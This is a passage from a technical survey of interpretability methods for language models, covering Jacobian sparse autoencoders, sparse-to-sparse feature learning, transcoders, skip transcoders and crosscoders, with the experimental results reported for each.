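$$J_{\text{active}} = \big(W'_{e,\text{active}}\, W_2\big)\,\mathrm{diag}\big(\sigma'(\mathbf{z})\big)\,\big(W_1 W_{d,\text{active}}\big), \qquad \mathbf{z} = W_1\hat{\mathbf{x}} + \mathbf{b}_1 .$$

The matrix $W_{d,\text{active}}$ holds the directions of the active input features, and $W'_{e,\text{active}}$ holds the encoder rows of the active output features. The middle factor contains the slope of each neuron. With ReLU neurons, the product is the same sum over active neurons as before.

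On Pythia-70M, a pair of Jacobian SAEs took 72 minutes to train on average, compared with 33 minutes for a single ordinary SAE. Training two ordinary SAEs would take about 66 minutes, so the penalty adds about six minutes.

### How much the Jacobian penalty helps

Farnik and colleagues found that the Jacobian had far fewer large entries than it does with ordinary SAEs. The other entries for active features were near zero rather than exactly zero, so a researcher still has to choose how large an entry must be to count as a link.

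With a moderate penalty ($\lambda = 0.5$), which Farnik and colleagues chose for Pythia-410M, the Jacobian was much sparser than with ordinary SAEs and prediction loss was only slightly worse. On Pythia-160M, all measures of accuracy got worse when $\lambda$ rose above 1, almost entirely because of the output SAE. Farnik and colleagues do not settle why, but one possibility is that the output SAE can lower the penalty by scaling down its encoder, which also shrinks its feature strengths.

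Description scores for individual features were about the same as for ordinary SAEs. The most strongly linked pairs of features also usually made sense, but Farnik and colleagues consider interpreting pairs difficult and leave it to later work.

They also repeated the experiment on a model with random weights. Unlike the description scores that Heap and colleagues studied, Jacobian sparsity clearly distinguished this model from the trained one. The Jacobian was sparser in the trained model even with ordinary SAEs, and the penalty increased sparsity more in the trained model than in the random one. So at least some of this sparsity reflects what the model learned, though this doesn't show that the model uses any particular link.

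A derivative can give a wrong prediction for a large change, as with the neuron that computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(A + B - 1.5)$. Farnik and colleagues tested for this by lowering one input feature's strength by 1, when the median strength was 2.5. For 97.7% of 10 million pairs of features, the output feature changed by almost exactly the amount the Jacobian predicted.

This result is encouraging, but in many of the pairs both the derivative and the change may be close to zero, which would make agreement easy. The test also changes one feature at a time, so it doesn't show whether the link between two features depends on a third.

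The Jacobian penalty makes links sparse on each token, but this doesn't guarantee a short list of links across all tokens. Suppose the MLP passes redness on to one output feature. On a red square, the separate dictionary has one link to that feature, with a derivative of 1. The merged dictionary also has one link on this token, from "red square", with a derivative of 0.71. It needs another link for red circles, but "red circle" is inactive here and adds nothing to the penalty. The merged dictionary therefore has a lower penalty, even though it needs twice as many links overall.

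An independent test found a smaller benefit. *SCALAR* (Fillingham, Gordon and colleagues, 2025) ranked the links between two SAEs by importance, kept only the most important, and measured how much the model's output changed. It repeated this with different numbers of links and combined the results into one score, which is lower when a few links are enough to keep the output close to the original. The model had four layers and only 216,000 parameters.

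The Jacobian SAEs' total score over all four layers was 8.5% better than that of ordinary TopK SAEs. They scored 24.5% better in the second layer and 9.6% better in the third, but 14% worse in the last. They also did worse in the first layer, where their score was about seven times as high as the TopK SAEs'. Fillingham and colleagues attribute this to poor tuning, though all scores in that layer were too small to affect the total much. The score also depends on how well the SAEs reconstruct activations, so it doesn't measure only how sparse the links are.

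The Jacobian method is also hard to extend beyond a single MLP. Layer normalisation makes each coordinate depend on all the others, so the efficient formula no longer works. Fillingham and colleagues replaced layer normalisation with a function that acts on each coordinate separately, but they still couldn't train Jacobian SAEs effectively across a whole transformer layer, including attention. Farnik and colleagues' version handles one MLP at a time and doesn't yet support the gated MLPs that most recent language models use.

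Fillingham and colleagues propose Staircase SAEs as an alternative. Each layer's SAE can reuse the features of all earlier layers and adds some new ones, with no change to the training loss. This creates many more possible links than ordinary SAEs have. Across whole transformer layers, Staircase SAEs scored 63% better than ordinary SAEs after adjusting for the number of possible links, but 29% worse without that adjustment.

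### Predicting the next layer's features

Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin (2026), in *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering*, change the training target instead. Their method, S2S, trains the features at one layer to predict which features will be active at the next, and how strongly. S2S isn't strictly an SAE, because its decoder predicts the next layer's activation rather than reconstructing the activation it was given as input.

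The first phase trains a separate encoder and decoder for every layer with $k = 64$. The decoder's output $\hat{\mathbf{h}}^{(t+1)}$ has to match the residual stream at the next layer, $\mathbf{h}^{(t+1)}$. The second phase lowers $k$ to 32 and works backwards from the last layer, whose features have to preserve the model's output probabilities. For each earlier layer $t$, the next layer's encoder is already trained and stays frozen. S2S applies that encoder to both the predicted activation and the real one, then compares the results:

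$$\mathcal{L}^{(t)} = \big\lVert \mathrm{TopK}\big(W_e^{(t+1)}\hat{\mathbf{h}}^{(t+1)} + \mathbf{b}_e^{(t+1)}\big) - \mathrm{TopK}\big(W_e^{(t+1)}\mathbf{h}^{(t+1)} + \mathbf{b}_e^{(t+1)}\big) \big\rVert_2^2 .$$

The model's output therefore enters the loss directly only at the last layer, and affects earlier layers through the features they have to predict. Training doesn't have to pass an error signal back through the language model, so it is much faster than end-to-end training. On Gemma-2-2B, S2S took 12.3 hours, compared with 8.2 for an ordinary SAE and 50 for an end-to-end SAE.

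Kaneko and colleagues measure the links by multiplying the next layer's encoder by the current layer's decoder, $M = W_e^{(t+1)}W_d^{(t)}$. Each entry shows how strongly one feature's direction points towards a feature at the next layer. With their method, a feature's five largest entries in GPT-2 Large made up 55% of its total weight on average, compared with 33% for end-to-end SAEs and 23% for ordinary ones. A control with the same amount of training, but with the next activation as its target instead of the next features, reached only 31%, so the difference comes from the target rather than the extra training.

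Another control by Kaneko and colleagues shows that concentrated links are weak evidence by themselves. They trained a direct map from one layer's features to the next layer's, bypassing the residual stream. Its five largest weights made up 77% of the total, averaged over eight models, but the feature scores at one layer predicted those at the next no better than if the activation hadn't changed between layers. The direct map explained 31% of the variance, compared with 59% for S2S. They acknowledge that both measures overlap with what S2S trains for.

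They rely more on interventions, which the training loss doesn't include. They edited features to change the sentiment or truthfulness of the model's answers, and adjusted the edits so that every method changed the output probabilities by the same amount. S2S changed sentiment or truthfulness the most in 15 of 16 combinations of model and task. Inserting S2S at one layer changed the output slightly less, on average, than inserting an end-to-end SAE (a KL divergence of 0.048 compared with 0.052). These results show that the features affect the output, but not that the links between features are correct.

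In GPT-2 Large, Kaneko and colleagues followed a feature for praise, such as "excellent performance", from layer 14 to layer 17 by taking the strongest link at each step. A chain like this shows which features correspond to one another, but not how the model computes one from another, because $M$ doesn't contain the weights of the model's attention or MLPs. The encoder also reads only one token's vector at a time. If attention brings in information from an earlier word, the features at that layer can't predict it unless the current token's vector already contains some sign of it.

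## How do transcoders make connections between features readable from weights?

A transcoder is a wide, sparsely active network trained to predict an MLP's output from its input. When a transcoder replaces the MLP, a feature acts directly on a later one through a single dot product of two fixed vectors, with no neurons in between. Others had already suggested the idea, but Dunefsky and colleagues were the first to study it in detail, to avoid tracing connections through the thousands of neurons between SAEs on either side of an MLP.

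### The same network with a different target

Let $\mathbf{h}$ be the vector that enters an MLP. The transcoder of Dunefsky and colleagues computes

$$\mathbf{f} = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e\mathbf{h} + \mathbf{b}_e), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{y}} = W_d\,\mathbf{f} + \mathbf{b}_d ,$$

and training minimises the average of

$$\mathcal{L}(\mathbf{h}) = \lVert \mathrm{MLP}(\mathbf{h}) - \hat{\mathbf{y}} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert \mathbf{f} \rVert_1 .$$

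A transcoder has the same encoder, decoder and penalty as an ordinary SAE. The only real difference is in the first term of the loss, which trains an SAE to reconstruct its own input but trains a transcoder to produce the MLP's output from the MLP's input.

As a result, each feature describes a small piece of what the MLP does. Its encoder vector $\mathbf{e}_i$ (row $i$ of $W_e$) detects a pattern in the MLP's input, and its direction $\mathbf{d}_i$ (column $i$ of $W_d$) is part of what the MLP adds to the residual stream in response.

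Training a transcoder takes little compute, because it needs only pairs of vectors from one MLP and the error signal doesn't pass through the rest of the model. Dunefsky and colleagues used 32 features for every dimension of the residual stream, or 24,576 for GPT-2 small. On one A100 GPU, training on 60 million tokens took about half an hour for GPT-2 small and three and a half hours for Pythia-1.4B.

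### From one feature to another

Suppose feature $i$ belongs to the transcoder at one layer and feature $j$ to the transcoder at a later layer. If feature $j$ is active, its strength is $\mathbf{e}'_j \cdot \mathbf{h}' + b'_j$, where $\mathbf{h}'$ is the vector that enters the later MLP. Leaving out layer normalisation for now, the contribution of feature $i$ follows in four steps:

1. Layers only add to the residual stream, so $\mathbf{h}'$ is the token's starting vector plus the outputs of all earlier attention and MLP parts.
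2. The dot product of $\mathbf{e}'_j$ with this sum is the sum of its dot products with each part. The earlier MLP therefore contributes $\mathbf{e}'_j \cdot \mathrm{MLP}(\mathbf{h})$.
3. If the earlier transcoder is accurate, its output can replace the MLP's. The contribution becomes approximately $\sum_i f_i\,(\mathbf{d}_i \cdot \mathbf{e}'_j)$ plus a constant from the decoder bias.
4. Feature $i$ accounts for one term of that sum.

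So the result is

$$\text{contribution of } i \text{ to } j = f_i \times (\mathbf{d}_i \cdot \mathbf{e}'_j).$$

The strength $f_i$ depends on the text, but the dot product depends only on trained weights, so it is the same for every text. Dunefsky and colleagues call these the input-dependent and input-invariant factors.

For example, suppose the earlier feature has direction $(0.6, 0.8)$ and the later one has encoder vector $(1, 0.5)$. Their dot product is $0.6 \times 1 + 0.8 \times 0.5 = 1.0$, so the earlier feature contributes 3 to the later one on a token where its strength is 3, and 0.5 where its strength is 0.5. If the later encoder vector were $(1, -1)$ instead, the dot product would be $-0.2$, and the earlier feature would make the later one less active.

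A researcher can compute the 1.0 without running the model on any text. Doing the same for every earlier feature and sorting the results gives a list of everything that could directly activate feature $j$. If both Polish and English surnames can activate it, both should be on the list, regardless of which appears in a particular prompt.

This doesn't work for SAEs on either side of an MLP, because the derivative that links their features depends on which neurons are active. A transcoder avoids this problem because its features replace the neurons.

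The derivation also works for the MLP's own neurons, at least in models where each neuron has one input vector and one output vector. The dot product of one neuron's output vector with a later neuron's input vector is also fixed. So the advantage of transcoders must be that their features are sparser and easier to interpret than neurons, not that their connections are fixed.

### What the dot product leaves out

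A large connection doesn't guarantee that the later feature will be active, because the formula gives only one contribution to that feature's input, and the total has to exceed a threshold. Suppose the later feature has a bias of $-2$ and nothing else contributes. The strength of 3 then gives $3 - 2 = 1$, but the strength of 0.5 gives $-1.5$, which ReLU sets to zero. If a third feature adds 2 on the second token, the input there rises to $0.5$ and the later feature is active.

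A transcoder feature that computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(A + B - 1.5)$ has connections of 1 to both $A$ and $B$ on every input, and the $-1.5$ is in the encoder bias, so a researcher can read the whole rule from the weights. But the feature still needs both $A$ and $B$ to activate, so transcoders don't solve the problem of dividing credit between features that only work together.

Layer normalisation adds a factor that depends on the text. Before the later MLP reads the residual stream, the model divides it by a number computed from the whole vector. Dunefsky and colleagues measure this number on the token they are studying and treat it as a constant. Dividing by it scales all direct contributions to a feature on that token equally, so their ranking stays the same. However, the same connection strength can contribute more on one token than on another.

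The formula also covers only the direct path. Feature $i$ might activate a feature $k$ in a layer between the two, and $k$ might then activate $j$. If $k$ is active, this path contributes

$$f_i\,(\mathbf{d}_i \cdot \mathbf{e}_k)(\mathbf{d}_k \cdot \mathbf{e}'_j).$$

With $f_i = 3$ and dot products of 0.5 and 2, the path through $k$ adds $3 \times 0.5 \times 2 = 3$, equal to the direct contribution above. Both dot products are fixed, but whether $k$ is active depends on the text. The number of possible paths also multiplies with every layer. Dunefsky and colleagues therefore search backwards from the feature they want to explain, keep only the largest contributions at each step, and repeat the search from those.

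Finally, some connections are probably accidental. The 24,576 directions of a GPT-2 small transcoder share a space of 768 dimensions, so most pairs overlap a little, and there are about 600 million pairs between any two layers. Two features can also have a large connection even if they are never active on the same text. The weights therefore show what could activate a feature, but we still need to measure connection strengths on real text to find what does.

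### Attention heads and token embeddings

A later feature can also depend on earlier words, which reach it through attention. At token $t$, an attention head adds up vectors from other tokens:

$$\sum_s a_{ts}\,W_{OV}\,\mathbf{x}_s .$$

Here $\mathbf{x}_s$ is the residual stream at token $s$, $a_{ts}$ is how strongly the head reads from that token, and the fixed matrix $W_{OV}$ determines what it copies. The dot product with the later encoder vector is $a_{ts}\,(W_{OV}^\top \mathbf{e}'_j) \cdot \mathbf{x}_s$. The vector $W_{OV}^\top \mathbf{e}'_j$ therefore works like an encoder vector at the earlier token, and the contribution of a feature there is

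$$a_{ts}\,f_i\,\big(\mathbf{d}_i \cdot W_{OV}^\top \mathbf{e}'_j\big).$$

If the dot product is 1.0, the strength is 3 and the head's attention weight $a_{ts}$ is 0.4, the contribution is 1.2. The attention weight comes from running the model on the text, and the method doesn't explain why the head attends to that token. The attribution graphs built on this method have the same limitation.

The same arithmetic connects features to tokens. Every token in the vocabulary has a fixed starting vector called its embedding. The dot product of that embedding with a feature's encoder vector shows how much the token would directly activate the feature. Dunefsky and colleagues call a feature's scores for all tokens its de-embedding. For one feature in the first layer of GPT-2 small, the highest-scoring tokens were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", so the feature seems to detect Eastern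 European surnames, mostly Polish ones.

De-embeddings are most useful in the first layer, where the residual stream contains little besides the embedding. For a feature in a deeper layer, a researcher can follow its connections back to first-layer features and see which tokens activate them.

### Describing features without seeing the text

Dunefsky and colleagues ran nine blind case studies to test how much these connections reveal. They picked features from the ninth of GPT-2 small's twelve layers and tried to work out what each responds to without seeing any text that activates it. They could refer to prompts by number, trace contributions on them, and use anything computed from weights. In most of the studies they also couldn't look at which first-layer features were active, because those features nearly reveal the words. The blinding matters because someone who has seen the text might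 notice only the connections that fit it.

Researchers guessed from one feature's connections that it responds to semicolons in academic citations. On the first prompt they traced, the current token contributed through two first-layer features whose top tokens were all variants of a semicolon. Earlier tokens contributed through attention heads, with features for years such as 1971 and 1973, for an opening parenthesis, and for surnames. The surname feature was in a middle layer, and they identified it by following its connections back to first-layer features for tokens like "kowski" and "Burnett". The text that most activated the citation feature matched their guess and included "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)".

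They count five of the nine studies as successes, two as mostly successful and two as failures. In one success, they correctly predicted that a feature was largely uninterpretable. In one failure, they guessed that a feature responded to "biology" as a field of study, but it responded to scientific subjects in general. The other failure involved what they call a local context feature, whose connections through attention were hard to interpret.

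Two follow-up checks show how much the transcoders lose. On a short citation, the citation feature had a strength of about 12 in the original model, but about 5 when transcoders replaced all the earlier MLPs. Another feature responded to "caught" with a strength of 20 in "He was caught" and 0.8 in "He caught the ball". With transcoders in place, the strengths were 16 and 9. Most of the distinction between the two uses had disappeared, so the connections read from those transcoders can't fully explain how the original model distinguishes them.

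### Which year comes after 1737?

Dunefsky and colleagues also used transcoders to study a behaviour that Hanna and colleagues had studied through neurons. Given "The war lasted from 1737 to 17", GPT-2 small tends to continue with a number above 37. Hanna and colleagues had found that MLP 10, the second-to-last MLP, is important for this. When Dunefsky and colleagues traced one prompt with transcoders, they also arrived at MLP 10, and at an attention head in layer 9 that feeds it.

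The team then ran all 100 prompts of this form, with starting years from 1700 to 1799, and looked at the MLP 10 features whose strengths varied most. They used the weights alone to find which first-layer features connect most strongly to these through the attention head. Two-digit numbers were among the top tokens of those first-layer features, which is unlikely to be a coincidence because GPT-2's vocabulary has over 50,000 tokens and only 100 two-digit numbers. Each of the MLP 10 features seems to respond to starting years in a certain range and raise the logits of the years that follow.

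To compare features with neurons, Dunefsky and colleagues kept only the $k$ features or neurons that varied most and set the rest to zero. They scored the model by the probability it gave to later years minus the probability it gave to earlier or equal ones. When $k$ was below 24, features scored higher than neurons. A handful of features recovered most of the model's performance, and matching that took many more neurons.

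Adding the 24th feature made the score drop sharply. This feature raises the logits of all years by about the same amount, which Dunefsky and colleagues suggest might explain the drop. That can't be the full explanation, because the score uses probabilities computed over only the 100 two-digit numbers, and adding the same amount to all of their logits leaves those probabilities unchanged. Either the small differences in how much the feature raises each year's logit matter, or the feature lowers the score indirectly, for instance by changing what the last layer computes.

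The full transcoder also didn't match the original model, whereas keeping every neuron would, because the neurons make up the MLP. On this task, transcoders give a shorter but partly wrong description.

### Interpretability and accuracy compared with SAEs

Readable connections would be less useful if transcoder features were harder to interpret. Dunefsky and colleagues compared 50 random features from a transcoder with 50 from an SAE trained on the input of the same MLP in Pythia-410M. The transcoder and SAE had similar L0 (44 and 48) and nearly the same effect on prediction loss. A human rater looked at the text that most activated each feature, without knowing whether the feature came from the transcoder or the SAE.

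| Rating | Transcoder | SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretable | 41 | 38 |
| Possibly interpretable | 8 | 8 |
| Uninterpretable | 1 | 4 |

With 50 features each, 41 interpretable features against 38 is no real difference. The gap was larger for features that seemed to respond to a single token regardless of context, which made up 16 of the SAE's interpretable features and 6 of the transcoder's.

They then compared the prediction loss of transcoders and SAEs at different levels of sparsity on GPT-2 small, Pythia-410M and Pythia-1.4B, this time using SAEs trained on the MLP's output. Transcoders did at least as well on all three models, and their advantage seemed to grow with model size. But the learning rate was tuned on transcoders and reused for the SAEs, so better-tuned SAEs might have matched them.

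### Skip transcoders

A later comparison was less favourable to the plain transcoder. Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, trained TopK dictionaries on the MLPs of Pythia-160M. With 32 active features, replacing the MLP with a transcoder raised prediction loss by 1.23%, compared with 1.10% for an SAE. With 64, the increases were 1.46% for the transcoder and 0.79% for the SAE. More active features should have made the transcoder more accurate, so something may have gone wrong in that training run.

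A transcoder with few active features has a structural disadvantage. If 32 features are active, a small change in the input can change the output along at most 32 directions, while a real MLP may respond along many more. Paulo and colleagues therefore added a linear path that bypasses the features:

$$\hat{\mathbf{y}} = W_d\,\mathrm{TopK}(W_e\mathbf{h} + \mathbf{b}_e) + W_{\text{skip}}\,\mathbf{h} + \mathbf{b}_d .$$

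This is called a skip transcoder. At the start of training, $W_d$ and $W_{\text{skip}}$ are zero and $\mathbf{b}_d$ is the MLP's average output, so the transcoder initially outputs that average for every input.

The detection score in the table below is a description score measured as accuracy, so guessing would give 50%. All of these dictionaries had 32 active features, and the SAEs reconstructed the MLP's output.

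| Model | Detection, SAE | Detection, skip transcoder | Loss increase, SAE | Loss increase, skip transcoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 70.2% | 80.9% | 1.10% | 0.73% |
| Pythia-410M | 72.7% | 83.8% | 0.49% | 0.43% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 71.7% | 79.4% | 1.50% | 1.00% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 75.8% | 79.6% | 1.60% | 0.53% |

The skip transcoder was better on both measures for every model. On Pythia-160M, the plain transcoder scored 78.7% on detection, so most of the gain in interpretability came from the transcoder and most of the gain in accuracy came from the skip path.

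Part of the gain in interpretability may arise because transcoders encode the MLP's input, while these SAEs encode its output. The input may contain patterns that are easier to describe. When Dunefsky and colleagues gave the transcoder and the SAE the same input, their interpretability ratings were almost equal. On other tests, Paulo and colleagues found that skip transcoders and SAEs did about equally well when a classifier used their features to detect labelled concepts. They were also about equally prone to absorption, where a feature such as "starts with L" stays inactive on "lion" because a more specific feature for that word activates instead.

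The skip path makes connections slightly harder to interpret. A feature can also reach a later one through the $W_{\text{skip}}$ of an MLP between them, contributing $f_i\,(\mathbf{e}'_j \cdot W_{\text{skip}}\mathbf{d}_i)$, which is still the feature's strength times a fixed number. But the skip path has no features of its own, so nobody can label what the MLP does through it. Paulo and colleagues expect skip transcoders to help with circuits because their error is lower, but didn't test this.

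### A model whose features are known

None of these comparisons shows whether the features are the right ones, since nobody knows the true features of Pythia or Gemma. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, avoided this problem by training a small language model with sparse MLPs on children's stories. In each of its five layers, only the 8 most active of 8,192 neurons can affect the MLP's output on any token, so that output is exactly a sum of 8 vectors from a known list. These neurons are also easier to describe than those of an ordinary model with the same prediction loss, with a description score of 0.87 against 0.61.

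The team trained an SAE and a transcoder on the output of the middle layer's MLP, each with 8,192 features and 8 active at a time. For every true output vector, they found the most similar direction in each dictionary. The average cosine similarity was 0.71 for the transcoder and 0.47 for the SAE. The transcoder left 1% of the variance unexplained, compared with 3.8% for the SAE.

The SAE receives the vector it has to return, but its encoder must identify which 8 of 8,192 overlapping vectors, in a space of only 256 dimensions, were added to produce it. The transcoder's encoder reads the MLP's input, where the model itself can distinguish these cases with one dot product per neuron. This difference may well explain much of the gap. Korznikov and colleagues attribute the gap more generally to the transcoder having to reproduce a computation, which rules out some convenient but wrong ways of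 dividing up the output.

The test favours transcoders, because the MLP has the same form as a TopK transcoder. The team also tried dictionaries with 4 or 16 active features and with other sparsity rules, and the transcoder still scored much higher. With 4 active features, for example, its similarity was 0.66, compared with 0.38. But all of these variants detect each feature with a single dot product, as the model's neurons do, and an ordinary MLP might not compute its features that way.

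Even in the best possible setting, with exactly the right number of features, the transcoder's directions had an average similarity of only 0.71 to the true ones, although it explained 99% of the variance. Any connection calculated from those directions would also be inaccurate.

### Transcoders in an image model

Transcoders also work outside language models. In *DifFRACT*, Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026) trained them on FLUX.1, which generates an image by removing noise in several steps and has separate MLPs for image and text. They compared transcoders with SAEs of the same design on both kinds of MLP at three depths. In all six comparisons, the transcoders were about as accurate as the SAEs at the same L0, or modestly better. The dictionaries also received the current denoising step as an input. Without it, the transcoders for the text MLPs had twice the error or needed several times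 as many active features.

Mazur and colleagues split each contribution into two factors, the earlier feature's strength and a virtual weight. Because they trace through many attention layers at once, the virtual weight includes the attention pattern for the current prompt. It therefore can't be computed from the model's weights alone, unlike the dot product for a direct path between two transcoder features.

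They also tested whether the connections are more informative than co-activation. FLUX.1 often draws a stop sign red even when the prompt asks for a white one. The team suppressed a feature for red and three others, chosen either from the red feature's traced connections or because they tended to be active at the same time as it. Across 240 images per method, choosing by connections produced the requested colour 82% of the time and choosing by co-activation 77%, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. Choosing by connections destroyed the object in 14% of images, compared with 22% for co-activation. For this purpose, tracing connections was only modestly better than using co-activation, which would also work with SAEs.

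### Transcoder features that match neurons

Researchers still use transcoders trained on one MLP at a time. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), for example, uses transcoders with 163,840 features on Qwen-3 models. But the advantage of transcoders over neurons is now less clear than the greater-than study suggested. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) examined 13 public transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models and found that many features closely match a single neuron in both their encoder vector and direction.

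The neurons in these models multiply two readouts of the input, so a neuron's output can be positive or negative. Shabalin and Piotrowski treat the two signs as separate units, each with its own approximate encoder vector. In the late layers of Gemma models, features that matched such a unit made up 6–37% of the dictionary, with higher shares in larger models. These features were active far more often than others, so they accounted for 58–83% of all feature activations in those layers. Matching features were much rarer in early layers.

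Shabalin and Piotrowski also built a replacement for the MLP from its neurons alone, keeping only the most active ones on each token. This worked badly until they trained a single linear map to adjust the replacement's output. It then preserved the model's predictions better than transcoders did, but reconstructed the MLP's output less accurately. Some of what transcoders reconstruct may therefore have little effect on predictions.

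Transcoder features were clearly better than neurons at capturing narrow concepts. For each of 1,500 two-token phrases, the team picked the transcoder feature and the neuron that best detected the phrase, then checked the text that activated each most strongly. The feature was responding to the phrase in 76% of cases, while the neuron almost never was.

Features that match neurons were also more reproducible. When Shabalin and Piotrowski trained a transcoder with about 32,000 features twice from different seeds, about 9,800 features appeared in both runs, and 7,600 of those matched a neuron. Dot products between these neuron-matching features are close to connections already in the model's weights. The other features varied more between runs and contributed little to the match between the transcoder's Jacobian and the MLP's, so transcoders may partly learn a mechanism different from the MLP's.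 Dot products between the remaining features can still be calculated, but there is less reason to think they describe the original model.

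## Do crosscoders find features that span several layers?

A crosscoder is a dictionary trained on several layers at once, so one feature can represent a variable that persists through many of them. Transcoders remove the neurons between two features, but each transcoder still has its own dictionary for a single MLP. In standard crosscoders, most features write to many layers, but their strength depends mainly on one or two.

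### One variable, many copies

A variable that one layer writes to the residual stream usually stays there, so each later layer's SAE learns it again. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton et al., 2024) gives an example with five consecutive layers. Two variables are present in all five layers, and a third, which the model computes from those two, is present from the third layer on. Separate SAEs for each layer would need $2 \times 5 + 3 = 13$ features to represent these three variables.

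Real SAEs do contain such copies. *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models* (2025) cites earlier work that found most residual-stream features change little across layers. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) matched features at neighbouring layers and compared their text descriptions. The descriptions had an average similarity of 0.68 for pairs with very similar directions and 0.16 for pairs with dissimilar directions. But nearly all the closest pairs responded to a single token, usually a name such as "Cruz" or "Matt", so this is weak evidence about more abstract features.

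A researcher could train ordinary SAEs on separate layers and match their features afterwards. *Mechanistic Permutability* (2024) does this using only the SAEs' weights. On Llama 3.1 8B, matching all the features became harder when more than 100 were active at a time. Reconstructing a later layer from an earlier layer's matched features also raised prediction loss more than using the later layer's own SAE. Some of the mismatch may come from the SAEs rather than the model, since even two SAEs trained on the same layer often learn different features.

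Another option is to train one ordinary SAE on the activations of every layer. In *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* (2025), Lawson, Farnik and colleagues found that a feature of such an SAE was often active at only one layer for a given token, although they had expected features to stay active in later layers once they appeared. One possible reason is that this SAE gives each feature the same direction at every layer, while the model may represent the same variable along different directions at different layers.

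### One set of strengths, one decoder per layer

The crosscoder of Lindsey and colleagues allows the direction to change. Let $\mathbf{x}^{(\ell)}$ be a token's activation at layer $\ell$. Each layer has its own encoder and decoder matrices, but there is only one list of feature strengths:

$$\mathbf{f} = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_\ell W_e^{(\ell)}\mathbf{x}^{(\ell)} + \mathbf{b}_e\Big), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}}^{(\ell)} = W_d^{(\ell)}\,\mathbf{f} + \mathbf{b}_d^{(\ell)} .$$

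In a crosscoder, feature $i$ has one strength $f_i$ per token and a separate direction $\mathbf{d}_i^{(\ell)}$ for each layer. The crosscoder treats directions in two layers as the same feature if they are active on the same tokens, even if the directions differ.

The loss adds up the reconstruction errors of all layers and penalises each strength according to how much the feature writes:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_\ell \big\lVert \mathbf{x}^{(\ell)} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}^{(\ell)} \big\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i \sum_\ell \big\lVert \mathbf{d}_i^{(\ell)} \big\rVert_2 .$$

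The directions no longer have a fixed length. If a feature's direction at a layer has a length near zero, the feature writes almost nothing there and adds almost nothing to that layer's penalty.

Suppose a feature has strength 3 and a direction of length 1 at each of four layers. Its penalty is $3 \times 4 \times \lambda = 12\lambda$, the same as the total penalty for four separate SAE features of strength 3, so this form of the penalty gives no advantage to sharing a feature across layers. The benefit of sharing is that the feature takes up one place in the dictionary instead of four, which leaves room for other features.

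Lindsey and colleagues could instead have treated the four directions as one long vector, whose length is $\sqrt{4} = 2$. The penalty would then be only $6\lambda$, which encourages sharing features across layers. They found that this version gives a better trade-off between reconstruction error and the total number of active features. They used the sum of lengths because it makes the loss comparable to the loss of separate SAEs, and they recommend the sum when layer-specific features matter.

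### Acausal and causal crosscoders

This basic crosscoder is acausal, because a feature can read from later layers and write to earlier ones. Lindsey and colleagues also describe two causal types.

| Type | Reads from | Writes to | What it can describe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acausal | All layers | All layers | Which patterns the layers have in common |
| Weakly causal | One layer | That layer and all later ones | How a feature persists after a given layer |
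| Strictly causal | One layer | Only what the model computes afterwards | What later steps add when the feature is active |

An acausal feature can't explain how the model computed layer 12 if the feature's strength depends on the activation at layer 12. Weakly causal features avoid this circularity, but they still have to reconstruct the layer they read from, so some may only describe that layer's activation. A strictly causal crosscoder has to predict activations it hasn't read. The cross-layer transcoder, for example, predicts the outputs of several MLPs and is now a common basis for tracing circuits. But a strictly causal feature still reads only one token's vector, so it can't represent what attention brings in from other tokens.

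Causal features can make circuits much shorter. Suppose a feature reads from layer 1 and writes as far as layer 10, where a second feature depends on it. A researcher can link the two directly instead of following copies through ten SAEs. But Lindsey and colleagues warn that this causal description probably differs from how the model computes. If an MLP at layer 5 erases the first feature's information and rewrites it along a new direction, the direct link leaves that MLP out. Someone relying on the graph would wrongly expect the link to hold if the MLP were disabled.

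A crosscoder variant for a single MLP shows more of what the MLP does. Its features read the vector that enters the MLP and reconstruct both that vector and the MLP's output. Lindsey and colleagues found that the features fell into three clear groups: those that wrote only to the input, only to the output, or to both. The MLP seems to have newly computed the output-only features, and a researcher can trace their inputs with dot products, as with a transcoder. One such feature responded to words for uniqueness, such as "special" and "exceptional", and its strongest inputs were features that each responded to a particular such word.

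Features that write both before and after the MLP often had quite different directions in the two places. So MLPs may pass many features on, changing only their direction. An SAE that uses one direction at every layer would miss this continuity.

### A crosscoder against 18 separate SAEs

Lindsey and colleagues trained an acausal crosscoder on the residual stream of an 18-layer model and compared it with 18 SAEs, one per layer. They present the work as preliminary. Which method came out ahead depended on what they held fixed:

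- **Total number of features:** The crosscoder had a much lower loss, because it didn't need to learn the same feature again for each layer.
- **Training compute:** The SAEs were better. At large budgets, the crosscoder needed about twice as much computation to reach the same loss. With $F$ features, it costs as much to train as 18 SAEs with $F$ features each.
- **Active features across the whole model:** The crosscoder reconstructed the activations far better for a given number of active features.

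In the last comparison, a crosscoder feature counts once even if it writes to all 18 layers, while a variable that persists through 18 SAEs counts 18 times. This is fair for someone who has to read the features, but it doesn't mean that each layer has a sparser description.

Restricting each feature to a few neighbouring layers reduced both the computation needed and the benefit, and no setting was clearly best. Weakly causal crosscoders used computation slightly more efficiently than acausal ones, but an acausal crosscoder could match their loss with a dictionary a third to a quarter of the size.

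The length of a feature's direction at each layer shows how strongly it writes there. Most features peaked at one layer and faded on either side, often gradually, and many wrote a substantial amount at most layers. A feature's directions at different layers were much more similar than expected by chance, but they still changed considerably, even between layers where the feature stayed strong.

A gradual rise in direction length across layers could mean that several layers each compute part of the feature, which Lindsey and colleagues call cross-layer superposition. It could also mean that one layer computes the feature and the next amplifies it. Direction lengths can't distinguish these cases, and the team says that doing so would require circuit analysis.

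### What a crosscoder feature actually reads

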